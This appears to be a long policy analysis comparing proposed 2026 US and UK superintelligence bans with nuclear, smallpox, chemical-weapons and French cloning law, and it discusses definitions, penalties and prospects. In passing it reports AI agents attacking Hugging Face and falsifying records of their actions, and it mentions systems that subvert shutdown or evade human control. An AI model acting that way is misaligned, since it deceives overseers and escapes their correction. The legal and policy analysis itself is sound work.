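| Reproductive cloning in France (penal code article 214-2, from Assemblée nationale) | An intervention meant to produce a child genetically identical to another person | Aim of producing such a child | None in the article | 30 years | None |

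For atomic weapons and smallpox, the minimum sentence rises to 30 years for anyone who uses them, or possesses them and threatens to use them, and to life if somebody dies.

None of these offences requires a victim or a wish to kill. Someone who built an atomic bomb as a hobby and kept it in the garage would get at least 25 years in prison. General endangerment laws, whose maximum sentence is often about a year, are therefore a poor guide to how severely a legislature may punish someone for creating a danger.

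### The nuclear penalty that the bill matches

Supporting a terrorist power's weapons programme carries a maximum of 20 years in prison, as does the basic nuclear materials offence. The nuclear statute's catch-all offence carries a maximum of two years, or 20 if the offender intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

But the minimum sentence for making an atomic weapon is 25 years, five years more than the maximum under the bill. The phrase "related to" makes the sponsors' claim defensible, but most readers will take "unlawfully developing nuclear weapons" to mean building a bomb, and the claim is wrong about that offence. The 20-year offence of supporting a weapons programme is also an odd match for an AI company, because it covers only the programmes of a "foreign terrorist power". That term means a designated terrorist organization or a state sponsor of terrorism,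 according to FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 832*.

The bill would have looked much harsher compared with the law before 2004. Until then, someone who made an atomic weapon without hostile intent faced at most ten years in prison, and before 1969 at most five. With hostile intent, the old penalties were death, life imprisonment or up to 20 years, according to the 1969 amending act. Congress introduced the 25-year minimum in December 2004, along with the minimum for smallpox. Its findings in the U.S. Code are about terrorists and rogue states, which nobody accuses the AI companies of being.

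A 20-year sentence is harsh by the 1969–2004 standard for bomb makers without hostile intent, whom AI executives resemble, and lenient by today's. The nuclear statutes also set lower penalties for lesser offenses, with ten years for an unlicensed reactor and at least 25 for a bomb. Sanders and Casar propose the same maximum for evading the temporary pause on advanced AI as for building superintelligence. If their proposal followed the nuclear statutes, evading the pause would carry a much shorter sentence.

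### France's crime against the human species

France's cloning law is a better precedent in one respect, because it set a very severe penalty, 30 years in prison and a fine of €7.5 million, for something nobody had yet done. *Présentation sommaire de la loi n° 2004-800 du 6 août 2004*, from the Paris public hospital group AP-HP, explains that Parliament created the crime in 2004 and placed it in the penal code directly after crimes against humanity.

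The law also punishes people other than the scientist who makes the clone. Georges Fenech, a member of the Assemblée nationale, noted in a 2004 question to the justice minister (*Question écrite n° 46147*) that joining a group that takes concrete steps to prepare the crime can bring a life sentence. Customers who let a laboratory take their cells for cloning face ten years in prison, according to French Business Law's *Article L2163-2*. When the health minister replied to Fenech in 2006, cloning embryos for medical research was punishable by seven years in prison.

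Fenech asked how the law would apply to cults. Two years earlier, Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, had claimed without proof that it had produced a cloned baby. The minister answered that France could prosecute a French cult leader based abroad, even if cloning was legal there, but that the new law could not apply to earlier acts. The statute, as published by ENS de Lyon, also required the government to report within a year on its efforts to get an international ban. Sanders and Casar likewise want a domestic prohibition followed by international agreements.

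Nobody has credibly reported a cloned child, although the technique is probably within reach, since Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. Few people want a clone, most cloned animal embryos die, and a doctor who tried it would lose the respect of nearly every colleague. These reasons explain the absence of clones better than laws like France's do, because the United States has no federal statute against reproductive cloning and has no clones either. Far more people want superintelligence, and the researchers who build it would gain status among their colleagues, at least at first.

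### Punishment in practice

He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, resembles an AI executive more closely than anyone else whom courts have punished for making something forbidden. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to protect them from HIV. He expected admiration, but in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. It also convicted two colleagues.

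Chinese rules already prohibited what He Jiankui did, but no specific crime covered it, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. China has since made implanting gene-edited or cloned embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. The case shows that a government can punish an ambitious scientist who believes he is helping people. But the prosecution came too late to prevent the births, and he went back to gene-editing research after his release in 2022. Prosecuting him was still useful because the harm was limited to a few children, whereas a prosecution after the loss of control over a superintelligence would be useless.

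Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, recruited trained chemists and built a plant to make sarin, a nerve gas. Its members killed eight people with it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Japan already had the death penalty for murder, but it did not stop the cult's members, who expected the end of the world and so were hard to deter with punishment. In 2018 Japan hanged 13 of them, including the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara.

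Yet a specific law might still have helped, because it would have given the police grounds to search the cult's plant. Police found traces of sarin in the soil near the compound several months before the subway attack, but making the gas was not itself a crime in Japan until parliament passed a law a month after the attack. This is a good argument for criminalizing dangerous preparations even when the threat of punishment deters nobody, though the police would still have had to use the law.

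Governments can also protect the offender. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s, used them for Pakistan's bomb and later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not been properly summoned. He confessed on television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. He spent about five years under house arrest and never stood trial for the sales. A German court did imprison one of his suppliers, the engineer Gotthard Lerch.

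Ten months after Khan's confession, Congress made supporting a foreign weapons programme an offence carrying 20 years in prison. All three of his customers were on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, so the offence fits someone like Khan well. The 20 years that the proposal's sponsors want for building superintelligence is therefore the same as the penalty for helping a hostile state to get the bomb.

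The Soviet state itself violated the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no inspectors. After signing it, the government secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 residents, and the government blamed bad meat. Soviet laboratories were still at work in 1990, when Congress passed its own law against biological weapons. That law's statement of purpose in the U.S. Code listed the Soviet Union among the treaty's signatories. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, but no court has tried the people who ran it.

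These cases are not a fair sample, because nobody hears about a chemist who decides not to make nerve gas for fear of prison. But they suggest that criminal law works best against private people in a country whose government wants to stop them. An American AI company under an American ban fits that description fairly well, but a state laboratory in a rival country doesn't fit it at all.

### Carol Bond's chemical weapon

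Weapons laws can also reach people they were not written for. In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her friend Myrlinda Haynes pregnant. Over several months she put irritant chemicals on Haynes's car door, mailbox and doorknob, hoping to give her a rash. Haynes usually noticed the chemicals, and her only injury was a small burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water.

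Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons statute, which Congress had passed to carry out an arms control treaty. The statute defines a toxic chemical as almost any substance that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm a person or an animal, but it exempts chemicals used for peaceful purposes. Because revenge is not a peaceful purpose, Bond had used a chemical weapon on a literal reading of the statute, and she received a six-year prison sentence.

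In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed, for different reasons, that Bond's conviction could not stand. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, held that Congress had not clearly meant to turn a local assault into a federal weapons crime, and reasoned that no ordinary person would call what Bond did chemical warfare. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the text plainly covered her, but that the Constitution did not allow Congress to go so far.

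Roberts could rule for Bond because the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" is narrower than the statutory definition. Most people think of gas in the trenches or on the Tokyo subway. "Superintelligence" has no everyday meaning for a judge to fall back on, since nobody has ever seen one. Sanders and Casar would ban systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor who read those words as literally as Bond's prosecutor read the chemical weapons statute could charge people whose work is far from superintelligence, such as a student who adapts a freely available model. Bond spent years in litigation before the Court cleared her, which is a good reason to fix the wording before anyone is charged.

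### How well the comparison holds

Weapons law already covers information as well as objects, so it matters less that a trained AI model is a file. Under 42 U.S. Code § 2275, someone who acquires secret nuclear data with intent to injure the United States can be sentenced to life in prison. The smallpox statute forbids people to "synthesize" the virus, since a laboratory could build it from its published genetic sequence. Training a frontier model also takes a building full of chips, so a law can deal with training much as it deals with a reactor. Possession of the finished file is a harder problem, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. Under 18 U.S. Code § 176, the government can seize and destroy dangerous germs, but deleting a model does little good if someone has kept a copy.

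Lawful uses of the technology behind superintelligence are a bigger obstacle. In 2004 Congress declared that private people and companies have no legitimate reason to make atomic weapons or smallpox without government permission, and hardly anyone objected. Superintelligence has no lawful users either, because it does not exist, but the chips, methods and staff that could produce it are already employed in translation and drug discovery. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* suggests that the bill would make the technology as taboo as enriched uranium. But enriched uranium is ordinary reactor fuel, which companies handle under licence. Nuclear industry staff who knowingly and willfully break the rules in ways that could seriously impair a basic part of a reactor can be fined up to $25,000 a day or imprisoned.

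Whether someone may legally make or keep a dangerous germ or chemical usually depends on their purpose. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may keep the same bacterium, and the chemical weapons law permits any peaceful industrial, medical or research purpose, according to the definitions on govinfo. A similar exemption would defeat a ban on superintelligence, because every company would claim a peaceful purpose, most of them truthfully. The case for the ban is that a well-meaning maker could lose control as easily as a malicious one. The smallpox law is a better model, because it punishes a private person who makes the virus even with good intentions.

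The smallpox and atomic weapons statutes let the government do what they forbid everyone else to do. The exception for atomic weapons refers to a section listed under "Military Application of Atomic Energy" in the Department of Energy's *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, so the law protects a state monopoly. A monopoly makes some sense for bombs, because a bomb does nothing until somebody decides to use it. But a superintelligence that its makers could not control would be no safer if the military had it. A ban that copied the nuclear exemption would move the danger from companies to the armed forces, perhaps with more secrecy. The chemical weapons law is a better model, since it lets officials hold weapons only until they can destroy them.

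Legislators who banned these weapons also knew what the weapons could do. Atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, and smallpox had killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. The case that superintelligence is dangerous rests on arguments, early warnings and forecasts that differ tenfold, and some people dispute that restricting it is safer. Gizmodo quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as saying the safest course is to "distribute it widely". Cloning shows that a parliament may punish severely even when no one has died, but France acted mainly on moral objections that its legislators largely shared, and there is no such agreement about AI.

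The comparison is weakest in identifying what is forbidden. A laboratory can measure whether uranium contains more of the isotopes 233 and 235 than natural uranium does. The smallpox law covers derivatives of the main smallpox virus that share more than 85% of its gene sequence or that of its milder relative, and a DNA test can show whether a child is a clone. Different experts would get the same results. No test could have settled whether OpenAI's president was right when he said that Astra could count as AGI. Until somebody devises one, a law that forbids superintelligence by name will resemble the chemical weapons statute under which Carol Bond was prosecuted more than the law on uranium. The duty to get a licence before building a reactor carries over best from nuclear law, because an inspector can check for a licence without knowing how intelligent a system is.

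## What the bills of 2025 and 2026 forbid, and whom they would punish

The American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, combines a ban on superintelligence with licences for large models, much as nuclear law bans private bombs and licenses reactors. Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The British bill has no licences but much longer prison terms, and it could punish people whose work is still far from superintelligence. An older US Senate bill would only require companies to submit their models for testing.

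### What the American bill bans

According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, one bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence. Because the ban covers acquiring and distributing, someone who downloaded a stolen superintelligence or posted a copy online would break the law even if they hadn't trained it.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text of the bill defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms humans cognitively in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system that was bad at poetry and law could therefore still be illegal if it could design and release a deadly virus.

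The sponsors seem to have narrowed the definition between announcing the bill and introducing it. Sanders and Casar's first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. The earlier wording would have covered AGI too, so OpenAI's president would have come close to admitting a crime when he said that Astra might qualify as AGI.

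The press release also no longer mentions systems capable of "undermining" the US government, only those capable of overthrowing it. That looks like an improvement, since a chatbot that spreads lies about an election could arguably undermine a government.

The bill would restrict precursors too, but accounts differ on how strictly. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for regulators. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified records of what they had done, so a ban on every system that can deceive people would probably cover models that companies already use. If deception is only a warning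 sign, those models could stay in use under supervision.

Casar seems to prefer the stricter version. In the press release he promises the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he also told reporters the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", which is Good's loop of machines designing better machines.

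### The pause and the charters

A pause on advanced AI would start as soon as the bill became law and would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a level companies passed years ago. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The pause would therefore stop the main work of every leading AI company in the United States. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems, and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. People could presumably keep using current chatbots but would wait longer for better ones.

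The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, Stan reports. The department would have to hire AI specialists, whom the companies it regulates can pay far more. The Department of Homeland Security opened in 2003, only two months after President George W. Bush signed the law creating it, but it mostly took over existing agencies and their staff.

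The president in office would strongly influence how long the pause lasted. A president who wanted faster AI development could fill the posts within months and issue lax rules, while one who disliked AI could prolong the pause for years by leaving some posts empty. A deadline or a precise test of readiness would reduce both risks.

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public. The department could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide. A board of AI experts would advise the department.

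The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks or subvert shutdown commands. This assumes that developers know how to remove a capability from a trained model. They usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves much of the ability in place. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence too, but it could only do that if people still controlled the system. The charters and advance plans are more useful than the power to destroy because they apply before anyone has trained the model.

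### Executives, hobbyists and whole companies

According to the sponsors' press release, any "person" who attempts to violate or circumvent the bans and pauses would face up to 20 years in prison. The bill itself appears narrower. Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms and fines apply to certain company decision-makers and "unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly violate the law.

A chief executive who approved an illegal training run would be an obvious target. An unaffiliated individual is presumably someone who works outside any company, such as a programmer who modifies a downloaded model at home. An ordinary engineer at an AI company seems to be neither an executive nor unaffiliated, so the bill would spare the staff, although they are probably easier to deter than their bosses.

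Companies could lose their authorisation to operate or be dissolved. If Alphabet lost its charter for advanced AI, it would have to stop developing its Gemini models. Dissolution would go much further, because Google Search and YouTube would have to close or find new owners, and more than 180,000 people would need new employers. Prosecutors might hesitate to ask for that. In 2002 a conviction for obstructing justice destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had about 85,000 employees. When the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, hardly anything was left of the firm.

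The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets associated with a violation. After a dissolution, the staff and investors would find it much harder to start again without the model, the code and perhaps the chips.

### The British draft

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The group published the draft before Alex Sobel introduced the bill in Parliament in September 2026, so the introduced version may differ in some details.

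The definition in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* does not mention intelligence. A superintelligence is an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to neutralise, displace or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Three kinds of precursor come with it:

- Resources, which are the measurable inputs to development. Computing power is the only one that the Home Secretary would have to put on the list.
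- Skills, which are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technologies such as weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction.
- Accelerants, which are research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build. Automated AI research is the one that has to be on the list.

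Suppliers of computing power would have to keep records of their customers if the Home Secretary designated them, and every supplier would have to report suspected crimes. The penalties for failing to do so are civil. The serious crimes are these, and each can bring a life sentence:

1. Intentionally doing work designed to develop superintelligence or to make its development easier.
2. Doing work with reckless disregard for the risk that it will develop superintelligence or make its development easier.
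3. Intentionally deploying or operating superintelligence.
4. Intentionally working on an accelerant.

Work designed to materially improve one of the listed skills counts as making superintelligence easier to develop. A person could therefore commit the first crime without coming close to building superintelligence. Suppose a London security firm trains a model to break into computer networks on its own, so that clients can find and fix their weaknesses. The engineers are deliberately improving the model's ability to hack, and they could not defend themselves by citing the benefits, a voluntary safety code or some other research purpose, because the draft rules out all three. A judge would presumably not give them life, but a literal reading makes them guilty, as it made Carol Bond guilty of using a chemical weapon.

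The ban on automated AI research has the opposite problem, because it would be fairly easy to avoid. It covers AI that determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of AI research, unless a person has specified or approved them before each material stage. The section on skills excludes human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the section on automated research has no such rule. A company could try to stay legal by paying an engineer to approve every stage without reviewing it.

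### Recklessness and everyone who took part

ControlAI's British draft defines recklessness more broadly than the Model Penal Code, which covers only people who consciously disregard a risk. The draft would also cover someone who failed to give a substantial risk "due consideration" when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have gone ahead. A developer who sincerely thought superintelligence was science fiction could therefore be reckless.

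If the work had materially improved a listed skill, the court would presume that the risk was substantial. The Home Secretary would also have to prescribe precautions, such as filtering training data and not rewarding dangerous behaviour. Failing to take them would normally be enough to show recklessness if the failure was connected with the risk. A company that took further precautions would get credit only for those meant to prevent it from building superintelligence. Guarding a data centre would not count, because it only manages the danger of a superintelligence that already exists.

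The draft also reaches much further down the staff list than the American bill. Anyone who is partly responsible for a crime under it, or who takes part in activities that contribute to one, is treated as having committed it. Even the technician who repairs the cooling system, whom ordinary accomplice law would probably protect, would need a defence, which requires showing all of the following:

- no intention of taking part in activities that might contribute to a crime,
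- no reasonable way of knowing that the activities might do so, and
- every reasonable step to avoid taking part.

The technician could probably manage that. An engineer who suspected that the project was illegal, objected at meetings and stayed for the salary could not, because the engineer knew what the project might be. The sentence would still depend on the person's role, control over the work and cooperation with the authorities, so the engineer should get a far lighter one than the chief executive. The draft also requires rules to protect whistle-blowers who act in good faith, including immunity from prosecution, and a way to report accidental breaches. These rules are essential in a law that makes nearly every employee a potential defendant, because without them the people who know most about a crime would have reason to keep quiet.

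Penalties for companies are lighter than in the American bill. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, as in Britain's Online Safety Act. Since

£18 million / 0.10 = £180 million,

any company with a turnover below £180 million would face the £18 million maximum, and a start-up with no sales could owe £18 million that it did not have. A company with a turnover of £50 billion could owe £5 billion. For a crime that continued, the court could add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day, which is about £6.8 million a day for the same company. The life sentences would probably have to do most of the deterring. The court would also have to confiscate the models, data, code and hardware involved, and have them destroyed unless they were needed as evidence.

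The main prohibitions bind the Crown, so the armed forces and intelligence services would have to obey them too. American nuclear law, by contrast, exempts the government. Sanders and Casar's press release applies their ban to any "person or entity" but does not mention the military.

The Home Secretary could also, without a trial, issue an emergency direction stopping a company's work for up to six months, with renewals, if one of its systems was developing a listed skill to a level that endangered national security. The company need not have broken any law, but ignoring the direction would be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. This may be the most useful power in the draft, because it would take effect while a prosecutor was still gathering evidence, and a mistaken direction would delay the company's work by some months rather than send anyone to prison.

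The criminal offences would apply only to activities with a substantial part of their technical or organisational steps in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so its British staff might commit a crime by designing a superintelligence that they trained on computers in America. A manager in California who directed the British part of the project could also be guilty.

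The draft also contains at least one mistake. The penalty for ignoring the prescribed precautions refers to section 13(7), which is about reviews by the Home Secretary, but the crime itself is in section 13(9). Taken literally, the section would leave the crime without a penalty. Parliament would need to correct this, though the fix is easy.

### Testing without a ban

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in September 2025. It would not forbid superintelligence. Its purpose is to give Congress evidence from tests before it decides how to regulate AI, according to the section summaries on Congress Docket, a website about pending legislation.

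The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders bill. Their developers would have to take part in a testing programme, which the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up. They would also have to hand over the model's code, training data and parameters on request. Testers would try to break each model's safeguards with methods as sophisticated as those of real attackers, and look for behaviour such as hiding capabilities or evading human control.

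A developer that did not comply could not deploy its model commercially and would be fined at least $1 million a day, as the bill's text on congress.wiki specifies. Over a year that comes to

$1 million × 365 = $365 million,

or about 0.7% of the revenue of a company that takes in $50 billion. A company that size could treat the minimum fine as a business expense, though a court could set a higher one. Nobody would go to prison.

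Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. The programme would also have to propose options, including possible nationalisation, which some companies might fear more than a fine. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill would appeal to a legislator who is unsure how dangerous AI is, because it would produce evidence and postpone the decision about a ban. But companies could train whatever they liked in the meantime, and a rule about deployment would come too late if a superintelligence escaped human control during training or internal testing.

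The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, also passed an ordinance on superintelligence, by 7–0 on 4 November 2026, and a veto was announced on 19 November. News reports conflict on the repeal clause in the final version. Indiana law requires two-thirds of the council's nine members to override a veto, so the same seven votes would be enough. Even then, the ordinance would have little force, because Indiana does not let cities imprison people for breaking an ordinance and generally limits their fines to $2,500 for a first violation and $7,500 for later ones.

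| Measure | Who could go to prison | Longest term | Penalties for companies | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Certain company decision-makers; individuals outside companies | 20 years | Dissolution, loss of authorisation, forfeiture | In committee in both chambers |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK, ControlAI's draft) | Anyone who takes part and cannot show a defence | Life | Up to £18 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is greater; daily fines; forfeiture | Introduced in Parliament |
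| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US) | Nobody | None | At least $1 million a day; no commercial deployment | In committee |
| Bloomington ordinance | Nobody | None | Small fines at most | Passed 7–0; veto announced |

### Supporters and opponents

Some people who build advanced AI support the American ban. According to Cappelletti, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Speaking for himself, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz said the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people who don't understand the technology. It doesn't show what most of their colleagues think, since the sponsors chose which statements to publish.

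ControlAI is the main advocate in Britain. Its head, Miotti (2026), argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

People who take the danger seriously disagree about the remedy. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors "deserve credit" but that he preferred a more measured approach, Roll Call reported. He has called for an enforceable deal between the United States and China. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, also wants an agreement with China, on basic inspections and safety standards. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. The bill would start the pause before any such agreement was reached and require the new department to work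 with the State Department to pursue agreements.

Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative column, accepts that advanced AI could be dangerous but objects to giving Washington so much power over it. It cites the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in 2025, while conceding that such comparisons do not prove an AI regulator would fail. It warns more convincingly that, because a cabinet secretary answers to the president, a president could reward friendly companies with charters and keep their rivals waiting. If the bill passed before January 2029, Donald Trump would appoint the first secretary, which ought to worry the bill's progressive supporters as much as its conservative critics. An independent commission whose members served fixed terms would be somewhat harder to misuse.

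Trump is the bill's most powerful opponent. He told the UN General Assembly in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams noted that he seemed unaware of the word's technical meaning, but his view of regulation is clear. He also said he would not stifle AI's growth and that whoever wins superintelligence "wins".

### What the polls asked

Polls suggest that many people would support some kind of ban, though campaign groups commissioned the best-known polls. The Future of Life Institute reported that 64% of the 2,000 American adults it surveyed in autumn 2025 thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. That figure includes people who only want to wait, so it doesn't show how many would support a permanent ban like the one in the Sanders bill. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025,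 60% of British respondents favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans.

The headline questions in both polls were about whether to allow the technology, so the answers are not evidence that the public wants to imprison anyone. Both polls came before the attack on Hugging Face, which may have raised support.

The ballot measures of November 2026 are even weaker evidence. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that American communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres and passed about 33 restrictive ones. The voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, and may have had no opinion about superintelligence.

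### Prospects after the elections

When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Republicans controlled Congress, and Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass. The sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won both chambers in the November midterms. Landes reports that Democrats won both, and that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, responded by calling for the bill's pause, federal regulation and permanent ban.

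The new majority will not take office until January 2027. The current Congress ends on 3 January, and every bill it has not passed lapses then. That includes S. 2938, which has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since 29 September 2025, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The sponsors can reintroduce the bill with the same text or a revised one, but it will have a new number and have to start over in committee. Anyone judging the American ban next year will need to check which version is current.

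Control of both chambers would let Democrats hold hearings and bring the bill to a vote, if their leaders chose to. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so it would need some Republican votes. Trump could then veto it, and Congress could override him only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. A ban on superintelligence is therefore very unlikely to become federal law before his term ends in January 2029, unless he changes his mind. A testing bill with sponsors from both parties has a better chance, though it has already spent more than a year in committee.

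The British bill faces a different obstacle because Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law, according to Out-Law. The government controls most of the time in the House of Commons, and a bill that has not passed by the end of the parliamentary session normally lapses. A private member's bill can still lead a government to adopt the idea in its own bill, and ministers could then change the offences and the life sentences.

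## Defining the forbidden system so that a court can recognise it

A law can describe a forbidden AI system by the harm it could do, by how its abilities compare with people's, by the amount of computation used to train it, or by its precursors. The American bill uses all four, while the British draft relies mainly on harm and precursors.

| Line drawn by | What someone would measure | When the maker could know | How it fails |
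|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether the system could disempower humanity | After a realistic simulation, or after the disaster | Nobody can test it safely |
| Capability | The system's performance against people's in many fields | After training and testing | The result depends on the tests, the people and the software around the model |
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | Before training starts | Better methods need fewer operations |
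| Precursor | Particular skills or kinds of research | During the research, or after a test of the skill | Ordinary products have some of the same skills |

### A lawyer's objection to outcome definitions

Some campaigners want to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 forum post by a corporate lawyer, objects that such a rule cannot apply until the extinction has happened, when nobody is left to enforce it. Other laws apply before any harm occurs. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security before anyone has stolen any data, and American export controls punish a company that supplies restricted software without a licence, whatever it intended. The lawyer wants a ban on AI to forbid specific dangerous abilities in the same way, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire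 resources on a large scale or systematically deceive people.

This objection works better against the campaigners' slogan than against the American bill. As Cappelletti reports, the bill requires only that a system have "sufficient capabilities" to do the damage, so a prosecutor could act before it did any. Proving that the system had those capabilities would be difficult, because nobody can let it try. Testers could give it a simulated power grid and fake officials to manipulate, but a jury would still have to decide whether overthrowing a simulated government showed that the system could overthrow a real one.

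A system's power also depends on the world around it. A model might be unable to overthrow a government that keeps its records on paper, but able to do so ten years later, once the army and the banks rely on AI. The model would then become illegal without anyone changing it, and its maker might have no way of knowing.

Putting numbers on the harm helps a court only a little. California's law on frontier models, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, defines a catastrophic risk partly as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A court could count the injured after an accident, but before one it would have to estimate a probability, as it would under the American bill. The threshold is also far below an existential threat, since an accident that seriously injured 51 people would meet it.

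Loose wording is easier to accept in an emergency power. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* would let a minister order British data centres to shut down as a last resort. The amendment defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". "Upend international stability" has no precise meaning, but a minister who misapplied it would only close some data centres for a while.

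### Replies to the lawyer

An earlier post, *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, questioned whether the lack of a clear definition is a fatal problem, since courts apply vague standards all the time and juries regularly decide whether somebody took reasonable care. The lawyer answers that society can survive a court confusing murder with manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about superintelligence. Companies would also treat a vague ban as they treat tax law, staying technically legal while doing perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to prevent.

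That prediction assumes that the penalties would be fines. The lawyer expects a ban to copy the EU's AI Act, which forbids companies from selling or using certain systems but lets them develop them internally. Executives who faced 20 years in prison would have more reason to avoid anything near an unclear legal limit. They might also abandon useful, legal work, and an American court might refuse to enforce a criminal law that vague.

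Another reply is that a slogan does not have to be precise as long as the statute is. American campaigners called for a ban on "assault weapons", and the law that Congress passed in 1994 named particular guns, listed features such as bayonet mounts, and limited new magazines to ten rounds. But that precision also let manufacturers get around the law by removing the listed features and selling very similar rifles. Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI call this kind of gap between a rule's wording and its purpose "governance misspecification", and they discuss compute thresholds as a possible example.

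The lawyer's model of a good definition is nuclear arms control, with its figures of 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. These figures are less like bans than the post suggests. The first two are the International Atomic Energy Agency's rough estimates of how much material someone might need for a bomb, and inspectors use them to decide what they must be able to detect. The missile figures come from a voluntary export agreement.

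They are useful anyway because physicists know what a bomb requires, but nobody knows what superintelligence requires. A list of forbidden methods written in 2026 could therefore leave out the one that eventually works, which is a good reason to keep an outcome definition as a backstop, at least for emergency powers.

### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

A definition based on capability doesn't require anyone to predict a catastrophe, but drafters have to choose how capable a system must be to be forbidden. Sanders and Casar changed the level in their American bill within three weeks. The table compares their first summary with their later press release, as reprinted by Orlando Advocate.

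| | 3 September 2026 | 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance compared with humans | "match or exceed" | "exceeds" |
| How widely | "across a broad range of domains or tasks" | "across most domains" |
| Systems that need changes first | Included if they "can easily be modified" | Not mentioned |
| Threat to the US government | "overthrowing or undermining" | "overthrowing" |

The first version did not even fit its own announcement, which MeriTalk described as a ban on systems that "surpass human intelligence".

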